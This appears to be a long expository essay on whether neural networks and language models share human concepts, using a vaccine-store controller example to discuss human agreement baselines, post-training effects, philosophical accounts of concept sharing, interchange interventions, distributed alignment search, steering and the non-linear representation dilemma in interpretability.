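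They then tested whether a person's definition predicts how that person uses the concept. Participants chose, for example, whether a tall oak in a wild forest or a small orchid in a pot better matched their idea of a plant. The researchers predicted that each person would choose the description closer to their own definition. These predictions were right 63.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked again, people made the same choice 89.3% of the time. Predictions based on someone else's definition were right 60.6% of the time, so using the person's own definition added only 2.4 points. Most participants were young and not native English speakers, and many may have written something close to a dictionary entry. Still, people's definitions seem to be a poor guide to the particular ways they apply a concept.

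### Using people as a baseline

No person agrees with everyone all the time, so it would be unfair to require a network to. An alternative is to measure how often two people agree on the same questions, and to accept the network if it agrees with people just as often. This human baseline is much better than an arbitrary target such as 95%, but a network can reach it too easily.

Suppose 70% of the staff answer "yes" to a question about the store. Two staff members chosen at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%. A network that always outputs "yes" matches a random staff member 70% of the time, so it beats the human baseline whether or not it has learned the relevant concept. A network can also beat one person's consistency with herself this way. If the engineer repeats her own answer 88% of the time because she slips at random, a network that always gave her more usual answer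 would match her about 94% of the time.

In a second paper, *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, Durstewitz (2026) found this pattern in real data. He used a large collection of word associations, in which people had written the first three words that came to mind for a cue word. He asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to do the same for 25 sensitive concepts, 20 times each, and compared the embeddings of the answers. For 22 of the 25, the model's answers were closer to people's answers, on average, than people's answers were to one another. But the distances between people's answers varied about 3.4 times as much as the distances between the model's answers.

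If people's answers scatter at random around a central point, the average squared distance between two people's answers is twice the average squared distance from a person's answer to the centre. A model that always answers from near the centre will therefore be closer to people, on average, than they are to each other. Durstewitz tested only one model with one prompt, but the same reasoning applies to any model that gives typical answers.

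An average can also hide that a model matches nobody. Suppose half the staff (the lenient group) count a ten-minute spell at 9 °C as cold enough, because it does no harm, and the other half (the strict group) count it as too warm. A test contains 100 moments, 50 of which are short warm spells like this. Two people in the same group agree on all 100, and two people in different groups agree on only the other 50. Two random people are equally likely to be in the same group or in different ones, so on average they agree on 75.

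Suppose a network agrees with the lenient group on 25 of the warm spells and with the strict group on the other 25.

| | Agreement with the lenient group | Agreement with the strict group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lenient member of staff | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| A strict member of staff | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| The network | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The network matches the human baseline exactly, but nobody shares its concept. It might accept the warm spells that happen in the morning and reject the others, which neither group would do. Deciding each warm spell by coin toss would give about the same score.

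Majority answers can be inconsistent. Suppose three inspectors each accept a batch exactly when its temperature record and packaging are both acceptable. Ana accepts both, so she accepts the batch. Ben accepts only the record and Carla accepts only the packaging, so they both reject it. Two of the three accept the record and two accept the packaging, but two reject the batch. A network that learned the majority answer to each question would break a rule that all three inspectors follow.

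Researchers can avoid most of these problems by looking at more than the average. On questions where people nearly all agree, a network should agree with them nearly all the time. On questions that divide people, it should consistently agree with some person or group. Researchers could check this by adding the network to Marti and colleagues' analysis as an extra participant and seeing whether it falls into a group. They also need to say whose concept they are testing for. The owner of the vaccines may want the network to share the concept held by the regulator who will inspect them, in which case its agreement with the average member of staff doesn't matter.

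### How training narrows the range

Language models first learn from a huge amount of text, which reflects many people's concepts. Developers then train them further to give answers that people, or other AI models, prefer. This kind of post-training seems to narrow the range of concepts the models reflect.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested small open models on Marti and colleagues' similarity task and on naming the colour they associated with a word. They compared five pairs of models, each with one model that had received preference training and one that had not. To imitate a population, they made the models' answers more random or told the model to answer as a person with a particular age, job and home town. They also tried putting unrelated or scrambled text before the question.

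No model was as diverse as people on the colour task, and only a few models, all without preference training, matched people's diversity on the similarity task. Models with preference training were usually less diverse than their counterparts without it, although one pair, based on Google's Gemma, was an exception in some settings. The simulated people disagreed at least as much as real people do, but the analysis rarely found distinct groups among them, which suggests that the disagreement was mostly noise. All the models were small, with 7 billion parameters.

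A loss of diversity shows that a model is unlikely to match everyone, so researchers have to find out whom it does match. The model could still have a human concept, just as the engineer does with her single concept of COLD ENOUGH.

Training can turn a small majority view into almost the only view a model expresses. In one common method, the best possible outcome of training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and their rewards are the shares of people who prefer them, 0.51 and 0.49. The more popular answer then has a probability of 88% when β is 100 and 98% when β is 200.

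In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained three models to favour one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon gave that side's answer by default, even on topics missing from the training. With more training, they also became worse at giving the other side's answer when told to. To find out whether the models were refusing or no longer knew the other side's answer, the researchers asked them to pick it from two options. In most cases where a model had failed to give the answer, it also couldn't pick it out. Training the models to pick it out restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved the default. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so the results don't describe ordinary commercial models, but they suggest that training can damage a model's grasp of a concept as well as its willingness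 to use it.

Newer and larger comparisons give different results depending on what researchers measure. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how well models predicted each response from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Post-trained models did slightly worse than the models they were built from. In the Qwen family, the gap grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Telling a model a participant's age, nationality and similar details hardly changed its predictions, so personas seem a poor way to recover individual differences. However, *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that two common kinds of post-training brought models closer to a pooled human representation of everyday concepts, although it compared few models.

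These findings are compatible, because a model can move towards the typical answer while becoming worse at predicting what individuals will say. But post-training can't only have made the models surer of the most common answer. That would have left their single best guesses as accurate as before, and Binz and colleagues found that those guesses became less accurate.

### One concept, many conceptions

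Some philosophers would say that experiments like these measure people's conceptions rather than their concepts. Durstewitz and Buehler borrow this distinction from the philosopher Tyler Burge. A conception is a person's own understanding of a concept, and it may be incomplete or wrong. A child and a bird expert have very different conceptions of FINCH, but a child who asks whether finches can swim is asking about the same birds that the expert studies. On this view, Marti and colleagues found ten to thirty conceptions of each concept, and people still share the concept itself.

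This is a good reply to the similarity data. It fits the bookends less well, because people disagree about whether FURNITURE includes them, though the concept may have no settled boundary there. The distinction between concept and conception also makes the vaccine store harder to interpret. A network that goes wrong when the thermometer sticks might have the concept COLD ENOUGH and a poor conception of it, or the concept LOW READING and an excellent conception of it. To decide which, we need to know what makes a concept the same when conceptions differ.

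Burge's own answer relies on deference to experts. He imagined a patient who thinks arthritis can occur in muscles and complains of it in his thigh. When his doctor corrects him, the patient accepts that he was wrong instead of replying that he meant something else by the word. His willingness to accept correction ties his concept to the doctor's, so they can share it even though the patient understands it badly. Burge's answer also avoids the holist's worry that any difference in belief makes a difference in concept.

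The original controller in the vaccine store can't defer to anyone, because it takes in sensor readings, not words, and its parameters are fixed after training. Engineers could retrain it with better labels, but that would be more like recalibrating a thermometer than persuading a patient that he was wrong.

A language model is a better candidate for deference to experts. If the engineer tells it that the thermometer has stuck, it may withdraw its claim that the store is cold enough. It would also have to resist bad corrections, since a model that accepted every correction would be deferring to whoever spoke last. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that even this wouldn't be enough. Words need certain intentions behind them to have meaning, it says, and language models can't plausibly have those intentions or make up for their absence through deference. People who think language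 models can have such intentions will not be convinced.

Even if a network could share a concept by deferring, that might not protect the vaccines. The patient shares the doctor's concept ARTHRITIS, but he will go on treating his thigh until she corrects him. Likewise, a network could share the engineer's concept COLD ENOUGH and still let the vaccines spoil before anyone corrected it.

### Keeping to the same topic

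Schroeter and Schroeter, in *Concepts as shared regulative ideals*, think that people share a concept when they are connected in the right way, even if they understand it differently. Suppose you read that Emmanuel Macron is younger than you thought, and then wonder whether he is shorter than Napoleon. It seems obvious to you, without needing evidence, that both thoughts are about the same man. The same thing happens when someone else says "Macron" in conversation. Chains of these connections link your thoughts to your own earlier thoughts and to other people's, and Schroeter and Schroeter call such a chain a representational tradition.

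They give three conditions for two thoughts to use the same concept of the kind that always refers to one thing:

- **Connectedness.** A continuous tradition links the two thoughts.
- **Congruence.** The thinkers' understanding and circumstances don't differ so much that no single interpretation fits both.
- **Univocal reference.** The point of the tradition requires one reference throughout, as it does for a name.

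The congruence condition deals with cases where a tradition drifts. According to a story that Schroeter and Schroeter take from the philosopher Gareth Evans, "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland, until Marco Polo mistakenly used it for the island. An unbroken chain of use connects the earlier speakers to us, but they were keeping track of a different place, so they had a different concept.

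On this account, concepts are easy to share, because people can join a tradition while disagreeing about almost everything in it. The account also explains why shared concepts matter. If one inspector says that the store was cold enough during an hour at 9 °C and another denies it, they contradict each other only if they mean the same thing by "cold enough", and otherwise evidence can't settle the matter.

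On this account, the original controller can't share the engineer's concept, because it has no words, exchanges no thoughts with anyone, and so isn't part of any tradition. A language model learned its words from people and uses them in conversation, so the case that it is connected is much stronger. But Schroeter and Schroeter define the connection by how things seem to a thinker, and describe concepts as ideals to which thinkers hold themselves. A language model may group together everything it has learned about Macron, as a person does, without anything seeming obvious to it. Whether the grouping alone would be enough depends on how much weight we give to the thinker's point of view.

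Training labels can lead to a mistake like the one in the Madagascar story. If engineers train a network on moments labelled "cold enough", and the labels all come from the thermometer, the network gets the words from the engineers but may learn to track the reading rather than whether it was cold enough, just as Marco Polo's successors tracked the island. Speakers could discover their mistake by looking at a map, but the network's mistake would rarely show, so the congruence condition would be hard to check.

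Years of smooth cooperation wouldn't settle whether two concepts are the same. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, distinguish speakers who agree from speakers whose concepts are merely compatible. They represented speakers with simple statistical models built from different collections of text, and could often align two models using features that didn't correspond to each other. They conclude that communication is better understood as avoiding conflict than as maximising agreement. An engineer and a network could avoid conflict for years while one tracked the temperature and the other the reading, if nothing they did together depended on the difference.

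Deference and coordination also concern a model's words, and the state that produces those words may not be the one that controls the compressor. The engineer could test this by telling the model that the thermometer was stuck at 5 °C in a warm store, and seeing whether the cooling increased or only the model's description of the store changed.

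## Causal role and the interchange test

A language model's description of the vaccine store and its control of the compressor may depend on different states. To find out what one of those states does, researchers have to trace its causes and effects, which make up its causal role. By this criterion, a direction in the controller matches the engineer's concept COLD ENOUGH if both have the same kinds of causes and effects.

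### Causes and effects

The criterion comes from functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not what it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) illustrates this with a deliberately simple account of pain. Injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause anxiety, wincing, a belief that something is wrong with the body and a desire for the pain to stop. On this account, any state that plays this role is pain, whether in a brain or a silicon chip. The criterion therefore suits comparisons between people and machines, which have almost nothing physical in common.

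Causal role is broader than inferential role. Suppose a song makes someone think of vixens. The song is part of the causal role of VIXEN in her head, but not of its inferential role, because she doesn't treat the song as evidence that a vixen is nearby. Researchers can therefore study a network's causal roles without deciding whether it reasons. In practice they ignore most of a state's causes and effects, such as electrical interference or the heat of the chip, and consider only how inputs set the state and how the state changes outputs.

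Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call these the input side and the output side. The input side is a function v = f(x), which gives the state's value v for each input x. The output side is a function y = g(x, v), which gives the output y for each input and state value. If a direction stands for COLD ENOUGH, f should give a high value when the store is cold, and g should make the controller leave the compressor alone when that value is high.

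A probe tests only f, so its accuracy would be the same even if no later layer used the direction. Conversely, a direction could have the output side of COLD ENOUGH but the wrong input side. For example, increasing it might reliably stop the compressor, even though it normally responds to the time of day.

### Swapping one variable

Researchers can test both sides together. They write a simple algorithm and propose which part of the network corresponds to each variable. Then they check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

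Suppose the controller can now close the store's door as well as run the compressor, and that the engineers propose this algorithm:

- If the store is cold enough, wait.
- If it is too warm and the door is open, close the door.
- If it is too warm and the door is closed, run the compressor.

The researchers choose a base input of 5 °C with the door open and a source input of 12 °C with the door closed. They run the algorithm on the base, but give the variable COLD ENOUGH the value it has for the source.

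| | Cold enough? | Door | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | Open | Wait |
| Source | No | Closed | Run the compressor |
| Base with COLD ENOUGH from the source | No | Open | Close the door |

They then do the same to the network. They run it on both inputs, copy the part of the activation that is supposed to stand for COLD ENOUGH from the source to the base, and let the later layers finish. This is an interchange intervention. If the part has nothing to do with temperature, the network will still wait. If it also carries information about the door, the network will run the compressor. The network will close the door, which it would do for neither input alone, only if it combines the temperature from the source with the state of the door from the base.

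Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition. They treat the network L and the algorithm H as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. An intervention i changes some of these rules, for example by fixing a variable at one value. Let τ translate a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For H to be a causal abstraction of L, this must hold for every intervention i that ω can translate:

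τ(L after i) = H after ω(i)

Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm.

For an interchange intervention, let e be the part of the network that turns an input into an activation, and r the part that turns the activation into an output. The alignment map φ rewrites an activation as two parts, φ₁ for the variable being tested and φ₂ for everything else, and φ⁻¹ turns the two parts back into an activation. The network and the algorithm agree on a base b and a source s if

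r(φ⁻¹(φ₁(e(s)), φ₂(e(b)))) = g(b, f(s)).

The left side is the network's output after the swap, and the right side is the algorithm's. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs on which the two outputs match. If the source is always the same as the base, the swap changes nothing, and the accuracy is how often the network and the algorithm give the same output.

A score can be misleading without a baseline. The store can be cold or warm with the door open or closed, which makes four situations and 16 pairs of base and source inputs. Suppose the network always gives the right output when nobody intervenes. If the researchers swap nothing, its output matches the algorithm's on 8 of the 16 pairs. If they copy the whole activation, it matches on 12, or 75%, because the door makes no difference when the source is cold. Only two of the 16 pairs require an output that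 neither the base nor the source gives alone.

In all four failures after copying everything, the source is warm and the door differs between the two inputs. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, look for patterns like this by dividing the inputs into a region where the proposed algorithm works well and one where it doesn't. *PLOT* (2026) points out that a high score supports the match only on the pairs that researchers tested, and doesn't by itself establish an exact causal abstraction.

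Interventions reveal differences that observation can't. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) compares networks trained on a task with images of digits. All of them were at least 97.6% accurate on new images of the usual kind, and those that relied on ink colour scored 100% because the colour never misled them in those images. The paper also proves that, whatever algorithm an auditor infers from observation alone, some network that fits all the observations will differ from it on at least 36% of the interventions. More observations don't lower this figure.

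### Distributed alignment search

So far the researchers have known which part of the activation to swap. Usually they don't, and it may not be any single number or group of numbers. Suppose one layer of the controller has two numbers, with these values:

| | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Cold enough | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Too warm | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The base gives (0, 2) and the source gives (0, 0). Copying the left-hand number from the source changes nothing, so the network waits. Copying the right-hand number gives (0, 0), so the network runs the compressor. Neither swap makes it close the door, so researchers who tried only these might conclude that the network doesn't follow the algorithm.

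But the two numbers add up to 2 when the store is cold and 0 when it is warm, and the right-hand number minus the left-hand number is 2 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed. If the researchers take the sum from the source and keep the difference from the base, they get (−1, 1), the activation for a warm store with an open door, so the network closes the door. The sum and the difference are directions at 45° to the original axes, so the researchers only had to rotate the axes to find the variable.

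Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced a way to find such rotations automatically, which they call distributed alignment search. It works as follows:

1. Train the network on its task, then freeze it so that nothing in it can change.
2. Write down an algorithm. For many combinations of base and source, use it to work out the correct output after a swap.
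3. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions of it to assign to each variable. Start with an arbitrary rotation.
4. Run the network on the base and the source, and rotate both activations. Copy the chosen dimensions from the source to the base, rotate the result back and let the network finish.
5. Compare the output with the one from step 2, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error. Repeat steps 4 and 5 many times.
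6. Measure the interchange-intervention accuracy of the final rotation.

Like a probe, the rotation in this method is trained on a frozen network. A probe learns to predict a label from the activation, while the rotation learns to make swaps have the right effect on the output, so a direction the network never uses doesn't help on its own. However, Sutter and colleagues warn that such a search can combine an unused direction with an unrelated one that affects the output. Passing the test is therefore necessary for a match but not sufficient.

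### Two pairs of shapes

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on a task that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if w and x match and y and z match, or if neither pair matches. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both true, while (A, B, C, C) is false. The researchers trained a small three-layer network until it answered every question correctly, including questions about objects that were not in its training data.

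They compared the network with three algorithms that solve the task perfectly. One works out whether w = x and whether y = z, then compares the two results. Another works out only whether w = x before the final step. The last stores only the identity of w and makes all the comparisons in the final step. The algorithms give the same answer to every question, so no test of the network's answers could distinguish between them.

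This table gives the highest interchange-intervention accuracy in the network's first layer. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| What the algorithm stores | Learned rotation | Best group of neurons from a search | Rotation replaced by the nearest match to single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether w = x and whether y = z | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Only whether w = x | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Only the identity of w | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

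The method clearly rejected the algorithm that stores the identity of w. The other two passed, and these results are compatible because the one that stores only w = x is a less detailed description of the same process. In the third layer, all three algorithms scored close to 0.5, perhaps because the network had already combined the two comparisons into an answer.

The search over groups of neurons missed the match because the network had spread both comparisons over the same neurons, and only a rotation separated them. The researchers estimated that an exhaustive search of every group of 16 neurons out of 32 would have taken about 19 years on the same computer. Learning the rotation took about eight minutes.

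They also checked whether the state for w = x represented the relation itself or just stored the objects for a later layer to compare. They trained another rotation inside the part they had found, looking for the identity of w, and it scored 0.50 to 0.51. The network had apparently recorded that the objects matched without recording which object w was.

The same check gave the opposite result for BERT, a language model that the researchers had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car" instead of "taxi". A learned rotation, with a perfect score of 1.00, found a state for whether one word implies the other. But a further rotation, scoring up to 0.98, split this state into one part for each word. BERT had stored the two words together and compared them later.

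The controller could pass the test for COLD ENOUGH in the same way. If the swapped part holds the temperature, and a later layer compares it with 8 °C, copying 12 °C from the source will still make the network close the door. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that the swapped part already encodes whether it is cold enough.

These results are strong for such small tasks, but the scores in the table are the best of three runs, measured on the examples used to train the rotations. A control experiment also gives some reason for caution. In networks with random weights, which answered at chance, the search could not raise the score when the layer was small, but could when the layer was at least hundreds of times larger than the input.

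Researchers have since applied the method to larger models. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits a 2023 study with showing that it works on large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses it to study how Meta's Llama model reasons about concepts that repeat in a cycle, such as the days of the week, and reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition.

### Steering

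Steering is an easier way to test the output side. Researchers push an activation along a direction and watch how the model's behaviour changes, without needing an algorithm or a source input.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, discuss the best-known example, a pattern that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. It became active when the input mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in many languages and under many descriptions, or was a picture of it. The pattern could still have represented BRIDGE or FAMOUS LANDMARK, so Templeton's team checked what else activated it. Other bridges and San Francisco landmarks activated it weakly, but it reached its highest values only for the Golden Gate Bridge.

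When they then held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to bring conversations on any subject back to the bridge. It had previously said that it was an AI with no physical form, but when asked about its form now, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge."

Beckmann and Queloz think the steering result matters because any model that predicts text well is bound to contain states that correlate with things in the world. Following recent philosophical work, they hold that a state represents something only if it also helps cause the model's behaviour towards that thing, in a way that explains why the behaviour succeeds. The bridge pattern does very well on the causal part, since it is hard to see why a passive by-product would make a model talk about that bridge in particular.

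The experiment is weaker evidence of how the pattern normally works, because no ordinary input would push it to ten times its maximum. An interchange intervention uses only values that the network produces for some real input. Steering experiments also rarely test an exact prediction. If the researchers in the vaccine store pushed their direction far up and the compressor stopped, the direction could represent either COLD ENOUGH or LOW READING.

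The best direction for detecting a concept is not always the best one for changing it, though researchers often assume it is when they steer with a direction found by a probe. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and both are on average 2 higher when the store is cold than when it is warm, so the difference between the averages is (2, 2). Suppose also that the left-hand number varies more for other reasons, with a variance of 4, while the right-hand number has a variance of 1. The best direction for telling cold from warm divides each difference by its variance, which gives (0.5, 2). This direction relies mostly on the right-hand number because the left-hand one is noisier. If the network uses both numbers equally, a push of fixed size along (0.5, 2) changes the output only 86% as much as a push of the same size along (2, 2).

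Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a series of directions, ranging from one designed to separate the two groups of examples to the difference between the groups' averages. They compared the directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that no direction could appear better just because it disrupted the model more.

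In all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that best detected the concept was not the one that steered the model best. The best steering directions were closer to the difference between the averages. Testing ten layers of each model gave the same result in 59 of 60 combinations. The best probe's direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference between the averages for truthfulness, and 99% to 111% for sentiment. So a poor steering result from a probe's direction doesn't show that the model lacks the concept or ignores it, and researchers should test other directions before drawing that conclusion.

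Sadeghi and Becker also moved directions from one model to another, using a translation between the models' activations fitted on neutral text. A translated probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance accuracy of the second model's own probe. A translated steering direction kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the second model's own direction, and lost more than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that models resemble each other more in what causes a state than in what the state affects. The evidence is not conclusive, because some of the loss may come from the translation, and 9 of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by rules they had set in advance.

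### Someone has to write the algorithm

An interchange test compares a network with an algorithm, not with a person. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) notes that the researcher supplies the algorithm and then tests it. A perfect score therefore shows that the network shares the human concept only if the algorithm describes how people use that concept. In the experiment with pairs of shapes, the algorithm that succeeded was the one psychologists commonly attribute to people. The experiment is good evidence that the network follows this algorithm, but it provides no evidence that people do. Researchers cannot yet swap one variable in a human brain without changing the others, so they have to rely on indirect evidence about how people use the concept.

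Functionalists have a similar problem. David Lewis proposed defining states of mind by writing down a theory of what they do, then replacing the name of each state with a variable. For the vaccine store, this might give "there is a state s such that readings of 8 °C or less tend to cause s, and s tends to cause waiting". Both COLD ENOUGH and LOW READING fit this description, so a match is stronger evidence that two concepts are the same when the description covers more of their causal role.

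The algorithm for the store has the same weakness. It takes a temperature as input, but the controller receives only the number from the thermometer. We could rename the variable LOW READING without changing any step of the algorithm or any result of the test. The researchers chose the name COLD ENOUGH, and a score of 100% does nothing to justify it.

A more detailed algorithm would help. Suppose the controller also receives the last six hours of readings, and the thermometer has read exactly 5.0 °C throughout, with the door open in a heatwave. The engineer would conclude that the thermometer was stuck and the store was warm. If the researchers included this inference in the algorithm, a controller that relied only on the latest reading would fail on these inputs. But they could include it only if they had already thought of it, and nobody knows how to write the whole algorithm for a concept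 such as FAIR or HARMFUL.

Researchers may not need a complete algorithm, however. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) observes that existing methods specify a complete algorithm but use only its output after each intervention. In principle, people could supply those outputs directly. The researchers could show the engineer the base and ask what she would do if the door were as it is but the store were as warm as in the source. Her answers would replace the researchers' guess about how she thinks, although different engineers might give different answers. Researchers can also get the algorithm from the network itself, as Li, Tan and colleagues did in a small logic task by repeatedly examining the cases where their current algorithm failed. The resulting algorithm describes the network better, but someone still has to decide whether its variables match any human concept.

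Even a perfect description of the controller's algorithm would leave out where its sensor readings come from. The interchange test starts from those readings and ends with a command, so the controller would get the same score if its thermometer were in the wine cellar.

### Causal abstraction as an account of computation

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue that a physical system, such as a brain or a chip, carries out a particular computation only if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the system, possibly after a translation such as a rotation. They think this captures an older idea in philosophy, that a system carries out a computation when its causes and effects have the same structure as the computation.

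They also use the algorithm to explain what the system's inner states represent. They require three things of a state that represents some property, which apply to the store as follows:

- **Information.** The state varies with whether the store is cold enough.
- **Use.** The controller uses that information to choose what to do, as a successful swap would show.
- **Misrepresentation.** The state can be wrong, for example if it is high when the store is warm.

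Misrepresentation is the hardest to establish. Suppose the controller works perfectly, except that it treats a reading of exactly 9.4 °C as cold. We could say that it has the concept COLD ENOUGH and makes one mistake, or that it has the concept "at or below 8 °C, or exactly 9.4 °C" and makes none. Strictly, the algorithm that includes the exception describes the controller better. Geiger, Harding and Icard offer two possible reasons to prefer the simpler one. The larger system around the controller may treat its response at 9.4 °C as an error and correct it, as engineers would by retraining it. The simpler algorithm may also better predict what the controller will do in new cases.

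The argument assumes that the system's inputs and outputs already have meanings, and explains only how the states between them get theirs. This is reasonable for the shapes task, where it is clear what the inputs stand for. In the vaccine store, it leaves open whether the input stands for the temperature or for the thermometer's reading, and the meaning of the inner state depends on the answer.

A more general objection is that the account is too easy to satisfy. If we allow any translation, however complicated, then under mild conditions every network that solves a task carries out every algorithm that solves it. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this result and keep their definition, because any such match would in principle let researchers control the network through the algorithm. They add that carrying out an algorithm, in this minimal sense, may not explain much. Besides understanding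 the cases we have already tested, we usually want to know what the system will do with new inputs or after more training, and an algorithm is a good explanation if it helps to predict that.

They illustrate this with a child who can do the task with pairs of pictures, some of shapes and some of faces. If she uses the algorithm that compares the two relations, and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If she fails, the state in her head stands at most for sameness among the kinds of pictures she has practised with.

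Researchers could test a language model that controls the store in the same way. They would find the direction for COLD ENOUGH using readings in Celsius, then repeat the swap on a log entry of 46 °F (just under 8 °C) without adjusting the rotation. If the swap still had the right effect, that would be better evidence that the model uses one concept for both scales. If it failed, the direction might represent only a low number next to the letter C.

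## How a network can pass the interchange test without the concept

The interchange test is only as strict as its alignment map, which picks out the part of an activation to swap. Researchers decide how complicated that map may be, and if they set no limit, a perfect score is no evidence that the network has the concept. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild conditions, some map will match any network to any algorithm for the same task if the map's complexity is unlimited. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this result.

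### A map that contains the answers

Suppose the vaccine store's controller gives the right command (wait, close the door or run the compressor) for all four combinations of temperature and door. The researchers want to show that it works out COLD ENOUGH first and then combines it with the door. Their map gives each of the four activations a code of two numbers:

| Situation | Code |
|---|---|
| Cold, door open | (1, 1) |
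| Cold, door closed | (2, 2) |
| Warm, door open | (3, 3) |
| Warm, door closed | (4, 4) |

The first number stands for COLD ENOUGH (1 or 2 means yes, 3 or 4 means no), and the second stands for everything else, including the door. If the base is a cold store with an open door and the source is a warm store with a closed door, replacing the base's first number with the source's gives (4, 1). This code means too warm with the door open, so the algorithm's command is to close the door. No input produces (4, 1), so the researchers can choose which activation it stands for, and they choose one that makes the network close the door.

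There are 12 mixed codes like this, and the researchers can fill in an activation for each by looking up the algorithm's answer. The controller then passes on all 16 pairs of base and source. But the map combined the temperature with the door, and the controller may never do so. The same method would work just as well on a controller that had only memorised four commands.

The general proof applies this idea layer by layer, under five assumptions:

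- Someone could list the inputs one by one, as with all possible texts or digital images. Even an endless list is smaller than the set of real numbers, so there are always enough codes and enough spare activations.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer. Otherwise one code might have to stand for two situations.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activation that produces it, so there is always one to choose for a mixed code.
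- The network has a number available for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one left over in each layer.
- The network solves the task when nobody intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for real networks. They prove that, if we ignore rounding, language models of the usual design with random parameters almost certainly meet the second. They also ran 1,280,000 random inputs through a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activation. The third can fail because some language models cannot produce certain words, but this seems to be rare.

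### Perfect scores from untrained models

The theorem shows only that a map exists, and researchers might never find it. To see whether they could, Sutter and colleagues used a small neural network as the map. This network can run backwards, so it could turn any activation into a code and back again.

The first task was to compare two pairs of shapes. Learned rotations again scored much lower in the network's third layer. With the more flexible map, the algorithms that compare the pairs scored almost perfectly in every layer, so the scores no longer indicated where the network makes its comparisons. Networks with random weights scored above 80%.

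The algorithm that stores only the identity of the first shape still scored about 50%, although the theorem guarantees that a map exists for it. Sutter and colleagues suspected that their map was too small to learn such a complicated match. When they fitted the map to only 1,000 examples instead of 1,280,000, it scored over 99% on those examples.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name.

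Only the two larger models learned this task. Yet the flexible map reached 100% interchange accuracy on models of every size with random parameters, which can't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The concept of the giver's position must have come from the map, since these models were untrained.

The test sentences were new to the map, but they reused names from its training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the random model's score collapsed, while a fully trained model with 410 million parameters still scored 100%. The random model's map had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general rule.

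### The non-linear representation dilemma

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. The trouble is that a network may store a real concept in a way that no rotation can isolate. Suppose a controller's layer has two numbers, which take these values:

| | Door open | Door closed |
|---|---|---|
| Cold enough | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| Too warm | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |

The second number gives the state of the door. The store is cold when the two numbers have the same sign, so the average activation is (0, 0) for both cold and warm moments, and no straight line separates the two groups. A linear probe or a rotation would miss COLD ENOUGH here. A map that multiplies the two numbers finds it, because the product is 1 when the store is cold and −1 when it is warm. If we combine the product −1 from a warm store with a closed door and the door value 1 from a cold store with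 an open door, we get (−1, 1), which is the activation for a warm store with an open door.

This non-linear map describes the controller well, and real networks may need similar ones. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a spiral. But a map flexible enough to find every such arrangement would also find a match in a random network. They call this the non-linear representation dilemma and have no principled rule for how complicated a map may be.

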